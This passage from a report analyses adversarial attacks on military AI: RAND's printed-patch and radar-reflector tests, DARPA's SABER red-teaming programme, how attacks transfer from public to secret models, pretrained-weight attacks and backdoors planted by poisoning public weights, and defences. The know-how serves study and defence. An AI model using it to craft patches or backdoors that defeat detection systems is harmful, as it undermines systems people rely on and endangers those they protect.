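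The calculation also depends on how many detections trigger an alarm. If the patch fails independently in each frame, the vehicle sets off an alarm roughly once every nine hours when the tracking software requires three detections in a row, but in about 58% of ten-second periods when it requires any three within ten seconds. The looser rule also produces more false alarms from rocks and sheds. The calculation also assumes that the detector finds the vehicle whenever the patch fails, although the detectors in the Jeep test missed the Jeep in some frames even without a patch.

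The 3.3-second figure is therefore best treated as an illustration that an attack with a high success rate per frame can still leave a vehicle exposed. It doesn't show how long a real vehicle would stay hidden. A test of that would have to report how long each successful stretch lasted, as well as the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

### Radar reflections and radio static

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture from the echoes a moving aircraft collects, and it works at night and through vegetation. A printed patch has no effect on it. Zhang and colleagues instead considered corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send radar pulses back to the sensor and appear as bright spots.

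This test was a simulation. They took a public set of radar pictures showing ten types of military vehicle on wider backgrounds, and trained a detector to locate and identify the vehicles. They then computed the reflection from a reflector one foot wide and added it to the pictures:

| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
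| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

A starting score of 57% is reasonable for this measure, since the same architecture scores between 40% and 60% on a standard set of photographs. The reflectors cut the score nearly in half, and retraining recovered almost all of the loss. The team added that reflectors are a poor way to hide, because bright spots in a radar picture are usually man-made objects and might prompt an analyst to send a camera.

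The recovery to 56% shows that a detector can learn to handle a trick its developers know about, when it is tested on the same simulated version of that trick. In a war, somebody would first have to notice that the detector was missing vehicles. The team didn't test larger reflectors, but expected that big enough ones could obscure a scene completely. They also pointed out that an enemy with suitable transmitters could put false information into the radar picture and fool analysts along with the model, so fooling only the model would make little sense.

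Their test of intercepted speech gives the most direct comparison between a computed attack and crude interference. They used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and a model that identifies who is talking:

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

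The crude methods mostly worked better than the computed attack, and they require no knowledge of the model. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair, because the computed attack was designed to fool models that transcribe speech and the team tested it on a model that recognises voices. It succeeded against a transcription model every time when the team fed it in as a file. When they sent recordings over a real radio link, the received sound was too noisy for the transcription model even without an attack.

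### Several sensors and quick repairs

Sensor fusion, which combines the results from several sensors before deciding what is there, is a natural defence against patches, since a printed sheet that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar or a radio receiver. The amount of protection depends on the rule for combining the results.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera finds a vehicle 90% of the time and the radar and the radio receiver 70% each. Each also raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. A patch then blinds the camera completely:

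| Rule for raising an alarm | Vehicle found without the patch | Vehicle found with the patch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 87% | 49% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor is enough | 99% | 91% | 14% |

Under the majority rule, attacking one of three sensors still hides the vehicle about half the time. Accepting a detection from any single sensor largely defeats the patch but produces about twenty times as many false alarms.

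Zhang and colleagues also warned that sensors can fail together, citing a road accident as an example. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. According to the official investigation, the software changed its label for her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of her earlier movements, so the software couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep a running record of each object even when the sensors disagree about what it is.

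Many small drones have few sensors whose data can be combined. The drone in DARPA's SABER programme has an optical camera and perhaps a thermal one. An attacker would still have to deal with both, but an army can't assume that every aircraft carries the three kinds of sensor in RAND's scenario.

Quick updates are the other safeguard. Zhang and colleagues compared AI with radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. They estimated that developing a countermeasure to an attack takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. An enemy who had painted a pattern the size of a football field would probably not want to repaint it every few days.

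They were less confident about noticing the attack, which depends on luck, spot checks and statistical warnings. An attack that hides something produces no alarm for an analyst to investigate. They also claimed that it is often trivial to retrain a model against a known example, but the attacker can then compute a new pattern. The army that adapts faster still gains some advantage, because a printed pattern has to reach the field and stay there.

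### What attackers bother to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies including Meta and Norton made a related argument about civilian security in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argued that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems instead of the mathematical methods that fill the literature. In a talk on the work, Apruzzese said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

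Researchers who study software that detects network intruders have taken up the point. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites it, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to question whether expensive defences are worthwhile. An outsider normally can't inspect or query such software, and network traffic has to obey technical rules that limit what an attacker can change.

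Raff and colleagues looked at cases that others had described as real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE. In some, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to do so.

This evidence applies only partly to armies. A criminal sending out thousands of fake login pages can keep trying easy variations until one works, but a missile crew hiding its launcher may get only one chance, and its government can afford to pay mathematicians. Armies also have little reason to report a successful deception to a public database. A soldier can use a printed patch without computing anything, so its user may look unsophisticated even if its designer wasn't.

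Other sceptics expect hackers to attack the software around a model. Smith and Ingram, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that attackers with access to a computer network often find it more practical to tamper with the AI system directly. Their view that academic attacks may fail in practice apparently draws on RAND's study, so the two sources aren't fully independent. A committee that advised the US Air Force similarly concluded in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that ordinary cyber threats often outweigh the ones specific to AI, but that an enemy could still use camouflage and deception against a system with strong cyber defences.

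If an enemy does get into the network, the laboratory results become more relevant. The attacker can then edit image files, the form of attack that cut detection of the vehicles to nearly zero. RAND's team reasoned that such an intruder would have more destructive options. But the victim may not notice for weeks that a detector is missing one type of launcher, whereas a crashed computer is an obvious sign of trouble.

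### DARPA's attempt to find out

DARPA started SABER because it considered the battlefield threat from these attacks an open question. The programme's manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Bastian, told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings. DARPA's call for bids of the same title (DARPA, 2025) explains why laboratory results may mislead. Researchers usually assume that the attacker already has the model's weights and controls the input exactly, whereas an adversarial patch in the field has to work despite glare, weather and a moving camera. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as upper bounds and wants to know how close an attack in the field can get to them.

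RAND's Jeep test fits this premise, since it took place outdoors and the attack largely failed. But the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that such attacks can't work. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that researchers know AI has weaknesses but haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine them to cause real harm.

The programme has two nine-month exercises. Each contains four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine, and the first uses only existing tools to set a baseline.

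| | Ground exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Self-driving ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| **Likely sensors** | Optical, thermal, satellite navigation, laser scanner, radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| **What the AI red team tries to do** | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| **How the system moves** | Along fairly predictable paths | Freely, with approaches from any direction |

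The red team starts without passwords, model weights or hidden access to the sensors, but DARPA plans to compare levels of access from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means a target the team can't query. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, and DARPA plans to vary how conspicuous the attacks are. A human supervises the system under test, so an attack that fools the model may fail if the supervisor steps in.

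DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means a more damaging attack.
- T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- The θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise.

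DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise, but it can rise that much without the attacks doing more damage. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an early attack leaves a vehicle at 80% of its normal speed (P = 0.8), with T and C both at 0.4. The score is 1 / (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.67. If the team reduces T and C to 0.05 and the vehicle still travels at 80% of normal speed, the score becomes 1 / 0.425 = 2.35, a rise of 41%. Rewarding lower T and C makes sense for a programme meant to produce usable tools, since armies care about cost. But a published score couldn't be used to judge the sceptics' case unless P were published with it.

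Even a successful exercise would not necessarily confirm the findings of papers about patches. The red team may also hack into the model or interfere with the sensors electronically, as long as the effect reaches the AI. If it slowed the vehicle by corrupting the AI's training data, printed patterns might still be useless.

Funding for this work began only recently. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks. DARPA planned SABER as a 24-month programme, with the ground exercise in months 5 to 13 and the drone exercise in months 14 to 22. If the programme started around February, the drone exercise won't end until late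 2027. No results appear to be public as of October 2026, and SABER's secrecy rules mean that the most useful ones may never be published.

### Decoys, low drones and newer attacks

RAND's test leaves out decoys, which might be the most effective kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, partly because they had limited time and money and partly because their sponsor preferred it. They left decoys for later work, although their scenario includes an enemy who tries to overwhelm the analysts with false detections.

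The arithmetic of the 99% patch favours decoys. If a painted sheet makes the detector report a launcher in just 1% of frames, it produces a false report every 3.3 seconds on average, whereas a patch that hid a launcher in only 1% of frames would be worthless. Fusion creates a similar problem, because accepting a report from any single sensor gives the best protection against hiding and the worst against decoys. The team noted one advantage for the defender, which is that every decoy an analyst recognises is a new training example. Armies have also long used dummy vehicles, so a computed decoy has to be cheaper or more convincing than an inflatable tank.

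The 100-foot limit also matters less for systems that operate close to their targets. A surveillance aircraft stays far away, but a small strike drone has to cross the last 100 feet, and a self-driving ground vehicle sees most obstacles from nearby. A patch that works only at close range might make the ground vehicle brake for something that isn't there. It may take effect too late against the strike drone, because at 20 metres a second the drone covers the last 100 feet in about a second and a half, and its software may already have a firm track of the target by then.

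RAND's results also come from one vehicle, one property, three detectors with the same architecture and one main method of computing patches. Two of the detectors had not been trained on desert scenes. Zhang and colleagues described the limit as approximate and said they had explored only a few of the possible combinations. All their detectors date from before 2023, but it isn't obvious whether newer ones would favour the attacker or the side using the detector. A better detector can recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels, and a patch on the roof is harder to make out at that resolution, but a better attack may need less detail in the pattern.

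Attacks can improve quickly, as happened during the speech part of the same study. While the project was under way, other researchers published a method that works without knowledge of the model and still works when played through the air. It succeeded in 34% to 68% of attempts when transferred between models, and in 70% to 100% over the air. Zhang and colleagues thought such attacks could be getting close to operational use, though most of the tests took place in quiet rooms with the speaker beside the microphone.

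The recent physical attacks on thermal and remote-sensing detectors in Waseda University's list could weaken RAND's conclusion, but only if the papers describe tests of a printed or built object under conditions like those of the Jeep test. They would have to report how many pixels covered the target, how the angle and weather varied, what the attacker knew, and how long the target stayed hidden. A high success rate on image files wouldn't weaken the conclusion, because RAND's team achieved that as well.

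Despite their scepticism, Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to follow the literature closely, because most new attacks, unlike new methods of hacking, appear openly in academic papers. They also advised it to rebuild and test published attacks. When they tried this themselves, they reproduced many of the attacks but failed with some, and suspected that the original papers had shown only the best examples.

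## Whether military models inherit the weaknesses of public ones

RAND's team ran the Jeep test with full knowledge of all three detectors. A real opponent would usually have to develop an attack on a public model and rely on it transferring to the secret one. If attacks rarely transfer, keeping a model secret is a fairly good defence that takes little effort, but if they usually do, anyone can look for the secret model's faults by testing a public one.

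### What a secret model can share with a public one

A military model can overlap with public models in several ways:

- If the developer used a public architecture, an opponent can train a network with the same layout.
- If the developer started from public pretrained weights, an opponent can download the same weights. Fine-tuning changes them, but often not by much in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures that appear in every kind of picture.
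- If the developer trained on public pictures, an opponent can use them too.
- Even if all of these are private, two networks that learn the same task by the same method may come to rely on the same patterns. Secrecy can't prevent this.

A developer can avoid public weights and data, but training from scratch takes many more labelled pictures, and pictures of military vehicles are scarce.

### What armed forces and their suppliers build on

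The best evidence about systems in use comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers, finds that Ukrainian engineers build target recognition on open-source vision models. This saves time and money, particularly on drones they expect to lose. ZIR System, for example, trained its model on open-source data and sells it in a module that locks on to targets from 1 km away.

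The Ukrainian defence ministry also has a large private collection of labelled footage. Vetted companies can train models on selected parts of it inside a protected environment, so a finished model may have started as a public one and then been trained on secret footage. According to the ministry's *Smart weapons*, more than 70 systems already use AI and computer vision against enemy targets. There seems to be no public list of the models these systems started from.

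A first version of a drone vision system takes little work to build. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes a developer who spent two weeks preparing data and then gave himself 48 hours to train two models. He used YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast object detectors that anyone can download. His model was a prototype, so it isn't evidence of what the army fields.

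Chinese military researchers use the same detectors. *Giving Precision Munitions ‘Eyes’ and a ‘Brain’*, a 2021 China Brief article by Alex Barker of the US National Defense University, reviewed 16 Chinese papers on recognising military targets. The researchers often relied on YOLO or SSD300, another open-source detector, and assembled their own training pictures. One student found too few targets in a military collection and added pictures from open sources. Barker argued that Washington should see this as an advantage, because knowing which algorithms China will rely on helps the United States find their weaknesses. His argument assumes that Chinese models keep the faults of the public ones.

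In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested 29 versions of detectors from eight public families. The team included staff from the European arms companies Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt. Seven of the eight families came with weights pretrained on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The team tested them on 3,316 video frames that only the project's partners can see, showing people and vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks. Even the best family only approached 30% average precision, and the team concluded that training on military pictures is still crucial. A useful military detector will therefore usually have been trained partly on pictures its opponent doesn't have, even if it started from public weights. The comparison doesn't show which detectors the companies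 build into their products.

American sources give more detail about data than about models. In 2018 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the Pentagon's innovation unit released xView, a public set of satellite images with a million labelled objects. According to DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, it came with a pretrained model. *Discovering pattern of life activity using machine learning*, by the satellite company Maxar, describes training a detector on xView and using it to find individual cars in Kabul. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project, as already integrated into military analysis, but the weights Maven's models started from don't appear to be public.

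The Russian case is even less clear. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports a Ukrainian assessment that this attack drone can use AI to search for and select targets. The Ukrainians identified its computer as a commercial Jetson Orin module, but that module can run many different networks, so identifying it doesn't reveal which one the drone uses.

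An opponent can still guess a model's design. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2022 that anyone who learned of an American image-recognition system could be fairly sure it used a CNN, because developers tend to follow the same academic advice. That guess is less reliable now, since the best detector in the European comparison, RT-DETR, uses a transformer. This design compares distant parts of a picture directly instead of relying only on small sliding filters.

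### Why attacks transfer

The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels shows how similar two models have to be for an attack to transfer between them. All its weights have size 0.01, a clean picture of a vehicle scores 0.5, and the attacker changes each pixel by ε = 0.01. An attacker who knows the target's weights can lower the score by 1. An attacker who has only a surrogate uses the signs of the surrogate's weights to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

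Where the surrogate's weight has the same sign as the target's, the change lowers the target's score by 0.0001. Where the signs differ, it raises the score by 0.0001. If the signs agree on a share *a* of the pixels, the score falls by

ε · m · n · (2a − 1)

where m is the size of the weights and n the number of pixels.

| Pixels where the signs agree | Fall in the score | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
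| 100% | 1.0 | −0.5 | No vehicle |
| 80% | 0.6 | −0.1 | No vehicle |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.1 | Vehicle |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | Vehicle |

The surrogate can be wrong about a fifth of the pixels and still produce a successful attack, because the threshold is 75% agreement. A larger change to each pixel (ε) lowers that threshold. At 70% agreement, an ε just above 0.0125 flips the label.

Using several surrogates also helps. Suppose three surrogates each agree with the target on 70% of pixels, and their errors are independent. If the attacker follows the majority at each pixel, the direction is right for about 78% of pixels. The score then falls by 0.57, which is enough to flip the label, though no single surrogate would have been enough. This is one reason to compute a patch against five public networks at once, as Brown and colleagues did. Real surrogates tend to share some errors, so the gain is usually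 smaller.

In a deep network, the gradient for a particular picture plays the role of the weights. Sitawarin and colleagues note that researchers have used the angle between two models' gradients to measure how well attacks transfer. In the linear example, 80% agreement corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, while two unrelated models would be at about 90 degrees. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Demontis, Melis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when the gradients are more closely aligned, and that some targets are easier to mislead than others, whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

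*Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023), a survey of the risks of open-source models, mentions one plausible explanation for why separately trained models would have similar gradients. Models learn faint patterns that mean nothing to people but help predict the right label. An attack that changes those patterns will mislead any model that relies on them.

The main evidence that military models could inherit the weaknesses of public ones comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. They added faint patterns to pictures so that a network mistook a dog for a cat, for instance, and labelled the altered pictures "cat". They then trained a new network only on these pictures, whose labels all looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary pictures far better than chance. The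 faint patterns must therefore have contained real information about cats, which other networks trained on cats would probably also find.

A private truck detector would presumably rely on some of the same faint patterns as a public one, because both learn from how trucks look in photographs. Other patterns may come from a particular camera or from video compression, and the two detectors wouldn't necessarily share those.

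How developers train a model may matter more than its architecture. When Sitawarin and colleagues chose public models for their defence to train against, the training procedure made the biggest difference. They compared ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training, and training on pictures with blur or similar damage. If this also holds for military models, a developer who designs a new architecture but trains it in the usual way may gain little protection.

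### RAND's test of what an attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues measured the value of secrecy directly. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and it labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times with the fast gradient sign method, each time giving the attacker different information. An attacker without the weights had to train a surrogate model. An attacker who didn't know the architecture always guessed the wrong one.

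| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Keeping everything secret saved 10 points of accuracy, so the attacker still did about 85% of the damage. A model that scores 18% isn't much more useful than random guessing, which would score 10% with ten classes. Keeping only the weights secret saved just 2 points.

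The difference between knowing only the data and knowing only the architecture is one point. Retraining the same network from a different random start could change the result by that much, so the test doesn't show which is more important to protect.

The team also repeated the attack that used no inside knowledge, this time heavily blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera or resolution. The target's accuracy was 20%, compared with 18% without the blurring. Blurring is a mild change compared with switching from colour to thermal images, but the small effect suggests that the attacker's pictures don't have to match the target's closely.

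These figures probably make transfer look easier than it would be against a military detector. CIFAR-10 images are very similar to one another, and Zhang and colleagues thought this might have let the attacker train a surrogate very similar to the target. The attack was also a digital one on a classifier, not a physical one on a detector. The team used one simple model, and its design isn't entirely clear. The main text gives it 64 hidden layers and the mistaken surrogate 32, but a note calls it a three-layer CNN, so those numbers may refer to filters.

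Another limit is that the attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and so doesn't make full use of the weights. This could make secrecy look less valuable than it is. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, would probably have reduced the white-box figure from 8% to nearly zero. It might not have improved the other attacks as much, because many small steps can fit an attack too closely to the surrogate.

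Zhang and colleagues still advised the Pentagon to protect its models, especially the weights and training data. They acknowledged that knowing these details gave an attacker only a minor advantage in their test, and that protection has drawbacks. Their better argument is that secrecy makes an attack more work. An opponent without the training data has to collect and label pictures, and one who doesn't know the architecture may have to try several. They recommended repeating the test on the models the Pentagon actually uses.

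The argument about effort is incomplete, though, because the attacker, an army that wants to hide its own trucks, may have better pictures of them than the people who built the detector. It can photograph the trucks whenever it likes, in every season and from any height, while the detector's builders have to rely on captured vehicles and whatever their drones manage to film.

### Attacks through pretrained weights

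Public pretrained weights can give an attacker more than a similar surrogate. Write the finished model as g(h(x)), where x is the picture, h is the group of early layers that came from the public model, and g is everything the developer added or retrained. Suppose the developer left h unchanged. The attacker downloads h and alters a picture of a truck, x, into x′ so that

h(x′) ≈ h(z)

where z is a picture of an empty field. Whatever g is, it now receives nearly the same signals that it would receive from the empty field, so it will probably give the same answer. The attacker doesn't need to know g, or even which classes it can choose between.

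Wang, Yao and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018). They attacked models that developers had adapted from public ones for tasks such as face recognition, and found ways to identify which public model a developer had started from. The attacks worked best when the developer had kept most of the public model's layers fixed, and much less well when the developer had retrained the whole network.

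Retraining every layer isn't a complete defence either. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong used only a pretrained model to compute a single faint pattern that they could add to any picture. The pattern remained effective against models fine-tuned from that model, although they had used no information about the new tasks. They targeted the early layers, which fine-tuning tends to change least.

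These results give a military programme good reason to keep the name of its starting model secret. However, they come from image files. A printed sheet on a truck changes only part of the picture, so it would have to hide the truck without making the rest of the scene look like an empty field.

Public weights can also contain a backdoor, a hidden response that somebody planted by tampering with the training pictures. The model might, for example, give one particular label whenever a white square appears. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that the model otherwise behaves normally, that tampering with less than 10% of the data is enough in many applications, and that it is hard to guarantee that any public model is free of backdoors. A military developer could fine-tune such a model without noticing the backdoor, although fine-tuning might weaken it. Anyone who studies the public model can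 find an ordinary fault, but a backdoor mainly helps the person who planted it, who knows what pattern to paint on a truck to trigger it.

### Tests on commercial services and newer models

Most transfer experiments use models that the researchers trained or downloaded. Commercial image-recognition services are closer to the military case because their owners keep the weights and data private. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a large set of attacks against the main cloud services. No surrogate architecture was consistently best, and simple surrogates, which earlier studies had favoured, didn't reliably help. They also concluded that researchers lack a well-defined measure of how similar two models are.

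Their study has mixed implications for secrecy. If no architecture is consistently best, hiding the target's architecture may protect less than expected. But the attacker also has no simple rule for picking a surrogate, and an attacker who can't query a military system can't find out which choice was right before using the patch.

The most alarming published figure, the 0% accuracy of undefended models in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, comes from the most damaging attack. An attacker who had to choose an attack without any feedback would often do less damage. The public models had also learned the same task as the target, with the same classes. A secret detector for armoured vehicles would have less in common with a detector for everyday objects.

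Recent work has moved to vision foundation models, which developers train on very large general collections and then adapt to many tasks. One of the best known is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues computed a single pattern that misled many versions of CLIP, as well as larger systems that use CLIP to interpret pictures. If many armies adapted the same few foundation models, one such pattern could threaten all their systems.

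But a detector that uses CLIP isn't necessarily exposed. YOLO-World, one of the detectors Liezenga and colleagues tested, uses CLIP to process the names of the objects it should look for, while a version of YOLO processes the picture. An attack on the part of CLIP that processes images wouldn't directly affect YOLO-World.

### What makes transfer fail

Changing the sensor is probably the most effective barrier. A printed pattern that misleads a colour camera may be invisible to a thermal one, which records heat. However, public designs can be adapted to thermal cameras. *YOLOatr* (2025) describes a thermal detector from the YOLO family, compares it with the public YOLOv5s, and reports up to 99.6% accuracy on targets as far away as 5 km. An attacker could therefore use a thermal version of YOLO as a surrogate, but would need materials that produce the right pattern of warm and cool areas.

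Simple changes to the training algorithm can also make earlier attacks fail, according to evidence cited in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020). That evidence concerns poisoned training data, so it may not apply to patches. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, including Nathaniel Bastian, who later became SABER's programme manager, wrote the paper for a working group of American defence and intelligence agencies. They considered the transfer of attacks between models especially relevant to governments, whose models may not be openly available.

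A large difference in architecture can make a military model less likely to inherit a public model's weaknesses. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk found that attacks don't readily transfer between CNNs and transformers. A defence that combined the two resisted black-box attacks well and lost no accuracy on ordinary images, but it failed against an attacker who had the weights. Such a defence would appeal to a military developer only while the weights stayed secret, and a small drone may not be able to run two models.

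Other ensembles have done less well. Sitawarin and colleagues tested TRS, which trains several models to differ from one another. They combined it with adversarial training and measured accuracy under the strongest attack from a public model.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% |
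| One adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| TRS ensemble with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the ensemble did slightly worse under attack than a single adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100 it did about 6 points better under attack but about 5 points worse on ordinary pictures. Both defences reduced accuracy by around 10 to 18 points compared with no defence. PubDef loses much less accuracy, though its tests excluded attackers who train their own surrogates.

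A developer who wants to keep using public weights can add attacked pictures during fine-tuning or start from a public model that has already had adversarial training. Ordinary fine-tuning may remove some of that model's resistance, so a careful developer would probably do both and accept lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Swapping models and scrambling pictures

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that depend more directly on secrecy. In the first, the developer splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and uses one of them. If an opponent steals that model's weights, the developer switches to one of the others. The stolen weights are then useful only for building a surrogate.

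However, each model learns from less data, which weakens it. When the attacker had no inside knowledge, a model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while models trained on a third of it kept only 10% to 12%. That is hardly better than the 8% that the full model kept when the attacker had its weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this kind of shelving makes sense only when theft is very likely.

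Retraining a model on new pictures avoids this loss, and Ukrainian engineers already do it often to keep up with decoys and camouflage. But a new model helps only if it differs enough from the old one. In the linear example, if the old and new models' weights have the same sign for 90% of the pixels, an attack built on the old model still lowers the new one's score by 0.8, which is enough to flip the label. A developer who fine-tunes the same public weights on slightly newer footage may get a model this similar to the old one.

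The second defence scrambles the pixels of each picture in a secret way before passing it to the model. Zhang and colleagues found that this made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. Accuracy on unattacked pictures fell by 20%.

Both effects occur because CNNs rely on neighbouring pixels. Scrambling a picture separates the pixels that form an edge or a wheel, so the network has to learn other, less useful patterns and shares fewer of its patterns with a public model. Scrambling would not protect a linear classifier, which would learn the same weight for each pixel in its new position, so the old attack would still work. Scrambling therefore protects a CNN by changing what it learns, which also makes it less accurate. That protection would probably end if an opponent recovered the scrambling rule from a captured drone.

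Ukrainian developers encrypt the software on their drones partly because the Russians can copy hardware within weeks. According to CSIS, encryption slows the Russians down considerably. It can also keep an opponent from extracting the weights and running a white-box attack. On RAND's figures, that saves 2 points if the opponent still knows the architecture and training data, and 10 if they know neither. Stolen weights can also reveal something about the training data, because, as Hintersdorf and colleagues explain, full access to a model makes it easier to work out which pictures its developer trained it on.

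### A test that would settle the question

None of this evidence involves a military detector that its developer fine-tuned on secret pictures and an opponent attacked from outside. A direct test would start with three detectors trained on the same private pictures:

1. One starts from public pretrained weights.
2. One has the same architecture but starts from scratch.
3. One has a different architecture and also starts from scratch.

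The attackers would have only the public model and photographs they had taken. They would compute patches, print them and put them on vehicles. If the patches worked much better against the first detector than the second, the public weights would account for the extra weakness. A difference between the second and third would suggest that the architecture was responsible. Any success against the third would have to come from tendencies that trained models share, or from the patch covering part of the vehicle.

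The testers would also need two controls to separate those two causes: a printed sheet of the same size with a random pattern, and a "white-box" patch computed with each detector's own weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that the random sheet hides a truck in 10% of passes, the white-box patch in 60% and the transferred patch in 35%. The white-box patch then adds 50 percentage points over the random sheet and the transferred patch adds 25, so an opponent without access to the weights would get half the effect.

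If one patch hid the vehicle in 65% of passes and another in 55%, the test would need about 370 separate passes with each patch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Thousands of frames from a single flight wouldn't count as separate passes. Shipp and colleagues similarly asked that tests of poisoning attacks use a fixed attacker budget, randomly chosen classes and statistical evidence instead of single examples.

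The final step would be to repeat the comparison on fielded systems, which often run compressed models on small chips and track objects across frames. SABER's planned comparison of different levels of access could provide some of these results, but they may stay secret. A group with private pictures, such as the European project's partners, could run the three-detector version on detectors that no army uses and publish the shares without releasing the pictures.

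## What armed forces and armed groups have taken from the open literature

Armed forces read the open research on adversarial examples, and some help produce it. But the most suggestive public case of its use in combat, the striped Russian trucks of 2026, seems to involve ordinary paint.

The evidence of military use varies a lot in strength, and the table lists it from weakest to strongest. If a military researcher cites an attack paper, someone has read it, but the researcher's army may have done nothing with it. Soldiers who disguise a truck to confuse a drone's software are worried about machine vision, but they may never have heard of an adversarial example.

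| Kind of evidence | A public case | Did it need published attack research? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the research | A researcher at a Chinese aeronautics institute cites Western attack papers | Yes |
| Adding to it | US Army staff co-write attack papers | Yes |
| Military writing and training | Chinese plans to attack an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power | For a small part |
| Products | Chinese camouflage, decoys and software for testing models | Only for the software |
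| Combat | Russian tyres on aircraft and stripes on trucks | Apparently not |

### A Chinese war game

*The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* describes how adversarial examples could disrupt a whole military operation. It appeared in 2022 at a workshop of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Its only author, Chen, works at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research institute of the state aircraft maker AVIC.

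The paper's 29 references are good evidence that Chen read the open literature. They include the papers that introduced adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method and the toaster sticker, as well as the American armed forces' manual on choosing targets and a study of machine-learning failures that the US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry supported. But Chen misdescribes a 2019 project with the Army laboratory, saying that researchers put stickers on real vehicles when they painted simulated ones. An army that follows the literature can therefore also overrate what it finds there.

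Chen's argument follows the "kill chain", the steps an attacker goes through to strike a target:

T = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)

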